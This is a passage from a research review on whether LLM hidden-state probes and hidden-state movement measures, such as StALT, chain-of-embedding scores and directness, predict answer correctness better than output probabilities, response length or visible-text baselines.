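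When the researchers stopped the model at the first attempt to which the probe gave a probability above 0.85 of being correct, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They concluded that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but don't make full use of this information. These results don't establish that the model assesses its own answers, because AUROC here pools attempts from all the problems, so a probe can score well partly by recognising easy problems. The main results also don't include a comparison with a predictor that reads only the text.

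Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided part of this problem by scoring each question separately. They studied facts, not reasoning, and defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

The value of K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for its length. Another, P(True), is the probability that the model outputs "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained mostly on questions the model could answer, each paired with one correct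 and one incorrect answer. The training data shared no subjects or answers with the test questions.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The generation probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. But the probe gave "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected that correct answer. K doesn't reflect this kind of error because it measures only whether the answers are in the right order.

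The researchers asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe's average K was higher than the best external score's for all three main models, by 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. The average gap of 40% is relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a probe with that advantage would rank 70% correctly. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

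Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while perfect selection would have reached 44.3%. So the probe often failed to identify a correct answer when the model had produced one. Gekhman and colleagues also found that P(True) did better than the other external scores in every setting, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. A study that compares a probe only with generation probabilities could therefore overstate the extent of hidden knowledge.

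In *Correctness Is a Direction*, the first version of their paper, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a difference-of-means probe from 50 questions. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave its answer. The probe beat that one score, but the model's output might contain more information than the score captures.

### A verdict in the output probabilities

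Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where such information gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as a negation or a swap of two names.

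The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data. A measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion reached an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model reached 0.642, so the wording explains only part of the result.

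Some of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone, since a negated sentence can look implausible without any premises. The probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. But on conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, it scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases it must have relied largely on how the conclusion related to the premises.

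The researchers then looked at the model's final scores for the two permitted answers. They defined the margin as

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

If the model has to choose between these two words, it outputs YES whenever m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5 and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The model outputs YES for all four, but both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so a threshold of 4.5 would give four correct answers.

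Something close to this happened in Qwen3-0.6B. The margin ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe or training, but every margin was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The researchers chose that threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

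Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They lowered the average margin to almost zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, so written reasoning probably did more than move the threshold.

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

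- The verdict is miscalibrated if the margin ranks the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place. A new threshold repairs the answers, and nobody needs the hidden states.
- It is concealed if the probe ranks the cases well but the margin doesn't. The information is readable in the hidden states, but the model's choice between the two answer words doesn't reflect it.
- It is absent if both do badly. In that case a linear probe has nothing to recover, although a different kind of reader might.

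Qwen3-0.6B's failure was mostly miscalibration. The probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin suggests a smaller concealed part, and that lead nearly disappeared in larger models:

| Model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
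| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one on written answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The margin avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write.

A second task showed the other cases more clearly. An ant moved around a grid, and the model had to say whether a proposed final position was right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to guessing, so the verdict was nearly absent. On shorter paths they reached 0.587 and 0.704. Both scores are still weak, but the probe's advantage over guessing was more than twice the margin's, so the output did not contain most of what the probe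 could read.

A new threshold could not fix another failure. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, its margin fell to an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, apparently because the model had confused the meanings of the letters.

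Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output. This fits their logic task well, but a misplaced threshold can't directly explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Gekhman and colleagues' metric, K, depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, a probe that ranks answers better than P(True) does is evidence of partial concealment. The two studies also differ in task and model, so how much is concealed may vary between factual recall and logic.

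### What the visible text already gives away

A one-word answer reveals little about whether it is right, but when a model writes freely, its mistakes may be obvious from the text. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and built a baseline from ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness. With correctness labels based on keywords, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new material, compared with 0.856 for the hidden-state probe.

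The probe looked worse with better labels, for which two large language models judged the answers by a strict and a lenient standard. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features then reached 0.947 and 0.970, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which are easy to see in the text. The keyword labels had a separate problem because they depended partly on the answer's wording, so a probe could predict them by picking up that wording without detecting whether the answer was correct.

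A correctness probe may read real information from the hidden states that was equally available in the text. This surface-baseline objection differs from the worry that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself, which researchers address with control tasks. The objection also applies to measures of how hidden states move during a response, some of which predict correctness.

A direct test is to combine everything visible into one predictor and then add the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the gain as

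Δ_H = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

where S is the information available without hidden states and H is the hidden states. Their S covered the model's answer, its form and wording, the question, and a group of confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions.

In one task, the models had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an error meant inventing one. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596, although Llama's fell to 0.0387 when the baseline also included its full response. The probe alone predicted errors better on the identifiers than on the multiple-choice questions, but it improved the baseline less on the identifiers. For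 Qwen, the identifier alone predicted invented entries with an AUROC of 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement.

The text of long reasoning can also predict correctness nearly as well as the hidden states can. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3's answers to hard mathematics problems were correct. The probe used the hidden states from all the steps so far and reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

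The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance as evidence that the probe used information specific to the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction. This modest gain can still matter to someone who monitors a model, but an AUROC of 0.81 would suggest a much larger gain if nobody had tested the text.

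### Difficult questions and bad attempts

Differences in question difficulty can inflate a probe's score even if the probe has no information about the reasoning. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard one. A probe that detects only which question was asked might score every attempt at the easy question 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts would be 0.90, counting ties as half, but it would not separate right attempts from wrong ones on either question.

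The choice of questions can make a probe look better at predicting correctness than it is. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that many tests combine well-known older facts with events from after the model's training data ended. The model tends to get the older questions right and the newer ones wrong, so a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year. Kazei added obscure older facts, which the model often gets wrong even though the answers were probably in its training data.

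The probe read the hidden state just before the model began its answer, and Kazei compared it with predictors based on the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was at most three percentage points higher than that of the best predictor, and on the obscure facts it was lower. But for Llama-3.2-3B on two other sets of factual questions, it was 21 to 25 points higher. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This might explain the difference, but no experiment tested it.

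Another way to control for the question is to show it to a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each question, before any answer. They trained probes on each model's states to predict whether that model, or one of the others, would answer correctly. If a model's states contain information about its own chances of being right that other models' states lack, a probe on its own states should predict its correctness best.

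On the full sets of questions, own-state probes had little or no advantage. Only Gemma's had a consistent one, of about 0.02 AUROC, and only on factual questions. But the models were right or wrong on the same questions roughly 80% of the time, so a signal that Gemma will fail usually also predicts that Llama will fail. This overlap could hide any private information in Llama's states.

The researchers then looked at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. They kept the probes they had trained on all the questions, because in a training set made only of disagreements, one model would be right whenever the other was wrong. On factual questions, own-state probes now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034. On mathematics they had no consistent advantage, and the differences ranged from −0.060 to +0.012. When the researchers included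 the larger Qwen3-32B, the overall pattern was similar, with weaker results on one factual dataset.

These results suggest that models have a little private information about factual recall. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success at mathematics depends mainly on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent, while recall depends on what a particular model has stored. Because their probes read only the question, they can't show whether private information appears once a model starts working on a problem, when two attempts at the same question may go differently.

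Testing whether hidden states can predict whether the reasoning will be right requires comparing attempts. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, Ouro-RLTT. The model runs its 48 layers four times for every token, so a probe can read the same layer on each pass. The questions were artificial logic problems whose answers were True, False or Unknown.

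In an earlier test, Kirin read everything before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". A later check found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so a probe could have been checking an existing answer. The new test read only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, and left out responses that had already given an answer.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. The baseline then reached 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything across questions.

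Kirin then compared correct and wrong responses to the same question. The probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%, while the baseline did so in 52%. Question difficulty can't explain this, because both responses in a pair answer the same question. The hidden states contained some information about whether that particular attempt would be correct.

Much of this information was also in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. Wrong responses also tended to reach an answer sooner. Over a larger group of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response reached an answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. The probe may have detected that the model was about to reach an answer early, which on this task was usually a sign of a wrong response.

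The result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe was correct on 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% with another version of the model, and both intervals included chance. The second model's result doesn't rule out a signal there, because it came from fewer questions and from even earlier in the response.

### Errors that a probe misses

Overall scores also hide differences between kinds of error. Subhnil and colleagues classified failed chains of thought by whether the model could still have reached the right answer. They cut each chain at many points, let the model continue several times from each one, and recorded the share of continuations that succeeded. If V_t is that share after step t, the best value still to come is

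V*_t = the largest of V_t, V_(t+1), …, V_T

where T is the last step. The researchers treat a chain as unrecoverable once V*_t is 0.1 or less. In a capability gap, this is already true before the model writes anything. In a near miss, it never becomes true, even though the chain ends in a wrong answer. They use the name PIT for a chain that starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at a particular step.

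Suppose a model generates eight continuations from the bare problem and eight more after each of the first four steps. Five succeed from the bare problem, then four, six, zero and zero after the successive steps. The drop from five to four doesn't count, because the count later rises to six. The third step is a PIT because successes fall to zero there and don't recover.

The correctness probe missed an error if, at the end of the chain, it still gave the wrong answer at least a 0.5 probability of being correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 81% of PITs and a similar share of capability gaps, but only 47% of near misses. Differences in length, difficulty, answer position and initial chance of success explained much of the difference between PITs and near misses. After the researchers adjusted for these factors, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a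 PIT than a near miss. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the adjusted difference was only 3.7 points.

One plausible explanation is that the probe partly tracks how easily the model could have reached another answer. If so, a model that makes a mistake and then reasons consistently from it may have hidden states much like those of a model that is right. Something similar happens with facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden states of some hallucinations largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detectors fail on them. As Ashuach and colleagues describe the finding, this happens when the model retrieves incorrect knowledge.

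The blind spot may lie in the probe rather than in the hidden states. The correctness probe scored a randomly chosen PIT above a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same layers, using the success rates of continuations as labels, and it scored the PIT higher only 40% of the time, so it usually favored the near miss. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a single probe's score as the model's own degree of confidence.

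Finding the step at which a chain goes wrong was harder still. PIT steps usually come late, at a median of 70% through the chain for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the larger one. The researchers therefore used a rule that always guesses the same relative position. For a chain of L steps, it picks step f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number, where f is a fraction fitted on other problems. With f = 0.7, it picks step 14 in a chain of 21 steps.

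In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the PIT step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, counting a guess within two steps as a success. An average of five such probes beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information beyond the length of the chain. In the larger model, the one probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

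The labels may be part of the problem, since they depend on as few as four continuations from each point. Also, for about half the chains, the hidden state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier step. A search that ran continuations at selected points located the PIT step within two steps in 80.4% of cases, but it used the same continuations that had defined that step.

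## Does the way hidden states change reveal reasoning?

Correctness probes need labelled answers to train on, and they often do badly on unfamiliar tasks. Several groups have tried to avoid both problems by measuring how far hidden states move while a model works, which requires no training. They can measure this movement from layer to layer at one token, or from token to token at one layer. If hidden states move differently when a model is working something out than when it is reciting or rambling, the distances alone might show which it is doing.

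### Distances across layers and across the text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, measured movement through the layers. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a response, which gave a chain of vectors from h_0 to h_L. They then took the distance and the angle between each vector and the next. One of their two scores is

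CoE-R = average over l of [distance(h_l, h_(l+1)) / distance(h_0, h_L) − angle(h_l, h_(l+1)) / angle(h_0, h_L)]

The other score, CoE-C, treats each distance and angle as the length and direction of an arrow, and measures the length of the average arrow. Across seven older instruction-tuned models, CoE-C averaged an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for the best baseline. On the other three kinds of task, it averaged about 0.64.

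The results depend heavily on how the components are combined. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-C reached 0.77 and CoE-R only 0.38. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* reports 0.29 for both on MATH-500 with the newer Qwen3-8B. Correct responses usually had the lower score there, so reversing the ranking would give 0.71. But knowing whether to reverse it requires labelled answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

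Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, followed the movement through the text instead. They cut each chain of thought into blocks of 500 tokens, averaged the hidden states in each block, and computed three numbers at every layer:

- Net change is the distance from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks.
- Cumulative change is the sum of the distances between neighbouring blocks.
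- Aligned change is the average cosine between each block-to-block move and the overall move from first to last. It is 1 if every move goes straight towards the end point.

Suppose three blocks lie at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 0). Each move has length 5, so the cumulative change is 10. The overall distance is 6, so the net change is 6/3 = 2. Both moves have a cosine of 0.6 with the overall direction, so the aligned change is 0.6.

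In three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters, tested on science, mathematics and route-planning problems, the three measures predicted correctness with average AUROCs of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73. The best predictor based on output probabilities reached 0.59. Using the measures to choose among several attempts improved accuracy by an average of 2.6% over majority voting, with up to 70% fewer tokens. Correct chains had more net and aligned change but less cumulative change, so their hidden states followed a more direct path.

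Chain length could explain part of this. Cumulative change is a sum, so it tends to grow with each block, while net change is divided by the number of blocks. If wrong answers tend to follow long chains, both measures will predict correctness even if the movement itself carries no information. Vilas and colleagues' baselines included output probabilities and movement between layers, but not length.

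### StALT

In May 2026, Kotaro Furuya and Takahito Tanimura of Hitachi proposed StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), a measure that combines both kinds of movement. They first compared correct and wrong responses from the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B. Token-to-token movement was larger in correct responses across many of the upper layers, mostly towards the end, while layer-to-layer movement differed at only a few layers. They therefore used token-to-token movement as the signal and layer-to-layer movement to decide which layers count.

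With h(t, l) as the hidden state for token t at layer l, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Measure how far each layer's state has moved since the previous token: time(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖. The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance.
2. Measure how far the state moves between neighbouring layers at the same token: layer(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖.
3. Turn the layer distances into weights with a softmax: weight(t, l) = exp(layer(t, l)/τ) / Σ_k exp(layer(t, k)/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the layer with the largest change, and is normally 1.
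4. Score the token by adding up weight(t, l) × time(t, l) over all layers.
5. Average these scores over all tokens from the second onwards.

For example, in a model with two layers and a temperature of 1, the layer distances at the first step might be 1 and 3, which give weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If the states have moved by 2 and 4 since the previous token, the step's score is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 4 ≈ 3.76. At the second step, both layer distances are 2, so the weights are equal, and movements of 1 and 3 give a score of 2. StALT is the average of the two scores, 2.88.

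Distances in real models are much larger, so the softmax can give nearly all the weight to the layer with the largest distance. With layer distances of 10 and 30, the smaller one would get a weight of about two billionths. Furuya and Tanimura varied the temperature and found that values near zero, which select a single layer at each token, gave almost the same results as a temperature of 1. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the AUROC was 0.777 in both cases and 0.725 with equal weights for all layers. So in practice, StALT measures how far a single layer's state moves at each token. If the same layer has the largest distance at most tokens, a much simpler formula might work as well.

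### Correct answers, short answers

Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models: three sizes of Qwen3, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b. For contrast, they also tested two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They split MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, into science and engineering subjects (STEM) and the rest. The baselines were the number of tokens, three measures of confidence from the output probabilities, CoE-R and CoE-C, and plain averages of the two distances.

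StALT did best on Qwen3, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.77 to 0.80 on the STEM questions. It reached 0.68 to 0.70 on the non-STEM questions, which depend more on recall. On the two models without reasoning training, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the measure reflects reasoning and not just correctness. But on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, StALT reached only 0.53 on the STEM questions.

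A baseline that rates responses with fewer tokens as more likely to be correct was a strong competitor to StALT. The table gives StALT's AUROC first, then the baseline's.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.67 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
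| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro, non-STEM | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.69 |

Across the three Qwen3 models and five sets of questions, StALT did better than the token count in nine of 15 comparisons and tied in four. For SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b, the token count did better in all ten comparisons.

StALT is an average per token, so it doesn't automatically grow with length, but it could still be higher in short responses for other reasons. To check, Furuya and Tanimura grouped responses of similar length and computed the AUROC within each group. StALT still predicted correctness, so it isn't only a stand-in for length. They ran this check only with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, and length still varied within the groups. The comparison also doesn't control for wording. Neighbouring tokens in an equation may well have less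 similar hidden states than neighbouring words in a sentence, in which case responses with more equations would score higher.

The StALT paper's claim that the signal lies in the size of the movement and not its direction is doubtful. Replacing the distance between neighbouring tokens' states with cosine similarity, which ignores size, gave AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.19 for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K. The paper treats these as failures, but reversing the score would give 0.81 to 0.84, as good as StALT. Cosine similarity falls when the direction changes more, so correct responses on GSM8K evidently had larger changes of direction too.

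### Removing the effect of length

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) examines the length problem more thoroughly. Its main measure is directness, the distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the total length of the path. The three-block path above has a directness of 6/10 = 0.6.

Longer paths are less direct even when the steps are random. In a random walk of n equal steps, the path length grows in proportion to n, but the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of n. Directness, which is that distance divided by the path length, is therefore about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems lead to longer responses, so their paths will seem to meander more.

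Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. For each model and layer, they fitted directness as a function of the logarithm of response length, subtracted the fitted value from the measured one, and correlated the remainder with difficulty.

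On programming problems, correcting for length changed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. Before the correction, harder problems seemed to produce less direct paths. After it, they produced more direct paths than their length would predict. The ordinary models had a corrected median of −0.04. The difference between reasoning and ordinary models was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and nearly vanished on the logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24), so the corrected pattern does not distinguish the two groups on every kind of problem.

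It is also unclear what the straighter paths mean. In most of the reasoning models, the pattern on programming problems was associated with more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty in the text, which might be expected to make a path less direct. The researchers also intervened on the hidden states along a direction that predicts difficulty, but larger interventions did not produce correspondingly larger changes in the paths. They describe their results as associations.

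### Changing how much the model has to reason

If StALT tracks reasoning, it should rise and fall with how much a model has to reason. Furuya and Tanimura tested this on Qwen3-4B, mostly with 472 mathematics problems that have whole-number answers.

StALT was lowest in the base model, higher in the finished model with thinking mode off, and highest with thinking mode on. Accuracy rose in the same order. But on GPQA-Diamond, StALT was highest with thinking mode off. Turning it on made responses nearly three times as long and substantially more accurate, but lowered StALT to the base model's level. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that the longer responses contain a lot of recall and comparison of options, which lowers the average. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Turning thinking mode on or off is their cleanest comparison because it leaves the model's weights unchanged,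 and it moved StALT in opposite directions on the two sets of problems.

Furuya and Tanimura also gave the model part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter as the model received more help. Average StALT fell with half a solution but returned almost to its starting level with a full one. The separate averages for correct and wrong responses both declined. They infer from this that the supplied reasoning replaced the model's own.

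The average StALT values for correct and wrong responses can both fall even if no response's value changes. Suppose two correct responses have values of 10 and 10, and two wrong ones have 8 and 4. If the help turns the response with a value of 8 into a correct one, the average for correct responses drops from 10 to 9.3 and the average for wrong ones drops from 6 to 4, while the overall average stays at 8. The drop in the overall average with half a solution is better evidence, because moving responses between the groups can't cause it. Comparing values for the same problem under the different prompts would be better still.

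In a third test, they trained the model on solutions to the same problems. StALT fell steadily while accuracy rose slightly, which they attribute to greater reliance on memorised patterns. On GPQA-Diamond, the same training lowered both StALT and accuracy. StALT can therefore fall whether accuracy improves or worsens. Training can also change the overall size of a model's hidden states, which would change StALT because it uses raw distances.

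### How far along is the model?

Hidden states also change with the model's position in its chain of thought. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a chain a token belonged to. They used DeepScaleR-1.5B and two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was off by an average of about one tenth of the chain.

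A probe could easily beat guessing by reading only the token's position, if it had learned how long chains usually are. It wouldn't need to detect any estimate of how much work is left. Such a probe would do badly on unusually long chains, because a token 4,000 places into a chain is halfway through if the chain has 8,000 tokens but a quarter of the way through if it has 16,000. These probes did badly on long chains too. Their accuracy fell to between 13% and 25% on chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which were not in the training data.

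The researchers then trained the models to write progress estimates into their reasoning. The best version had an average error of 16 percentage points on mathematics, and about the same on a set of logic and spatial puzzles unlike its training data. But formulas based only on token position and typical length were often more accurate on those puzzles. The researchers did not test the linear probes on these puzzles.

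Progress is partly unpredictable because a model can finish the same partial chain in different ways. When Qwen3-4B continued each of 3,000 partial chains eight times, the implied progress differed from its average by only 2.7 points, so most of the 16-point error must have another cause.

### Does more movement mean more reasoning?

Vilas and colleagues found more total movement in wrong answers, while Furuya and Tanimura found more movement per token in right ones. Both can be true, because a longer chain can move less per token and still move more in total. For example, a chain of 1,000 tokens that moves 4 units per token covers 4,000 units, while a chain of 3,000 tokens that moves 3 units per token covers 9,000. Averaging over 500-token blocks, as Vilas and colleagues did, also removes most of the token-to-token changes that StALT measures.

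COCONUT, a very different kind of model, reasons by feeding vectors back into itself instead of writing words. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) compared COCONUT's correct and incorrect paths and found no substantial differences in how tightly the points clustered, the shape and continuity of the path, or its directness.

A single number also discards most of the information about a change. For example, moves of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have the same length but opposite directions. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) tested the speed, acceleration, curvature and total length of paths through the layers as ways to pick the correct answer from several candidates. Speed worked best, but none of these numbers consistently matched the model's own accuracy across datasets. A small neural network trained on the full movement vectors transferred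 between tasks better than ordinary linear probes. However, it needs labelled examples, so it lacks the main advantage of simple distances.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, tested whether a model's hidden states get closer to the right answer as it reasons. They used seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B from different stages of training, and trained nearly linear probes to predict the correct answer from the last layer's state at successive points in the reasoning. Probe accuracy stayed roughly flat on a factual task and rose on hard reasoning tasks, with the largest rise in strong reasoning models. On an easy deduction task, where the probes were almost perfect before the model wrote anything, accuracy tended to fall as the model reasoned.

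Training for reasoning typically improved the accuracy of probes applied before the model wrote anything by less than five percentage points, while the accuracy of the written answers often rose by more than 20. The initial hidden states were also poor predictors of whether the final answer would be right, with AUROCs below 0.6. After the reasoning, the AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

To find out what drove the improvement, Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction-tuned model's reasoning with other text. A row of dots, repeated copies of the question and reasoning about an unrelated problem did not raise probe accuracy, although the model had to process every extra token. Reasoning written by another version of the model brought the accuracy close to that of the probes on that other version. This suggests that the meaning of the text mattered, and that extra computation and movement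 in the hidden states were not enough. As in Kirin's first test, though, some later probes may have detected an answer that the text had already stated.

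## Can hidden states show what kind of step the model is taking?

The distance between two hidden states measures how much the state has changed, but it doesn't identify what the model is doing. TheNState may change by similar amounts when the model recalls a date, adds two numbers or abandons an approach. To tell such steps apart, some researchers use labelled examples of each. The labels have to be proxies, taken from the words the model writes, from the task and the position in the response, or from the instructions in the prompt. Other researchers use an algorithm to group the states without labels.

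### Labels from the model's own text

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) studied three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models reasoned through 500 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o then split each chain of thought into short passages and gave each passage one of six labels: initialising (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking. In a chain about a riddle, for example, GPT-4o labelled "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty and a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking.

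For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction by subtracting the average hidden state across the full dataset from the average across passages with that label. They included the token just before each passage, in case the shift to that behaviour begins there. To choose a layer, they estimated how strongly adding the direction at each layer would change the next-token probabilities. They excluded the early layers of the 8-billion-parameter model because the directions there closely resembled the vectors that represent particular tokens at the network's input, and so might have represented only certain words.

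On 50 new tasks, adding a direction generally made the corresponding behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The behaviours tested were uncertainty, backtracking, example testing and adding knowledge. Most of the directions had little in common, but those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, perhaps because models often express doubt before they change approach.

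The researchers used GPT-4o's labels both to find the directions and to measure the behaviour, so labelling mistakes could affect both. If GPT-4o relied on words such as "wait", a direction that only made the model write "wait" more often would look like a direction for backtracking. The researchers report that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours and sometimes labelled ones that weren't there.

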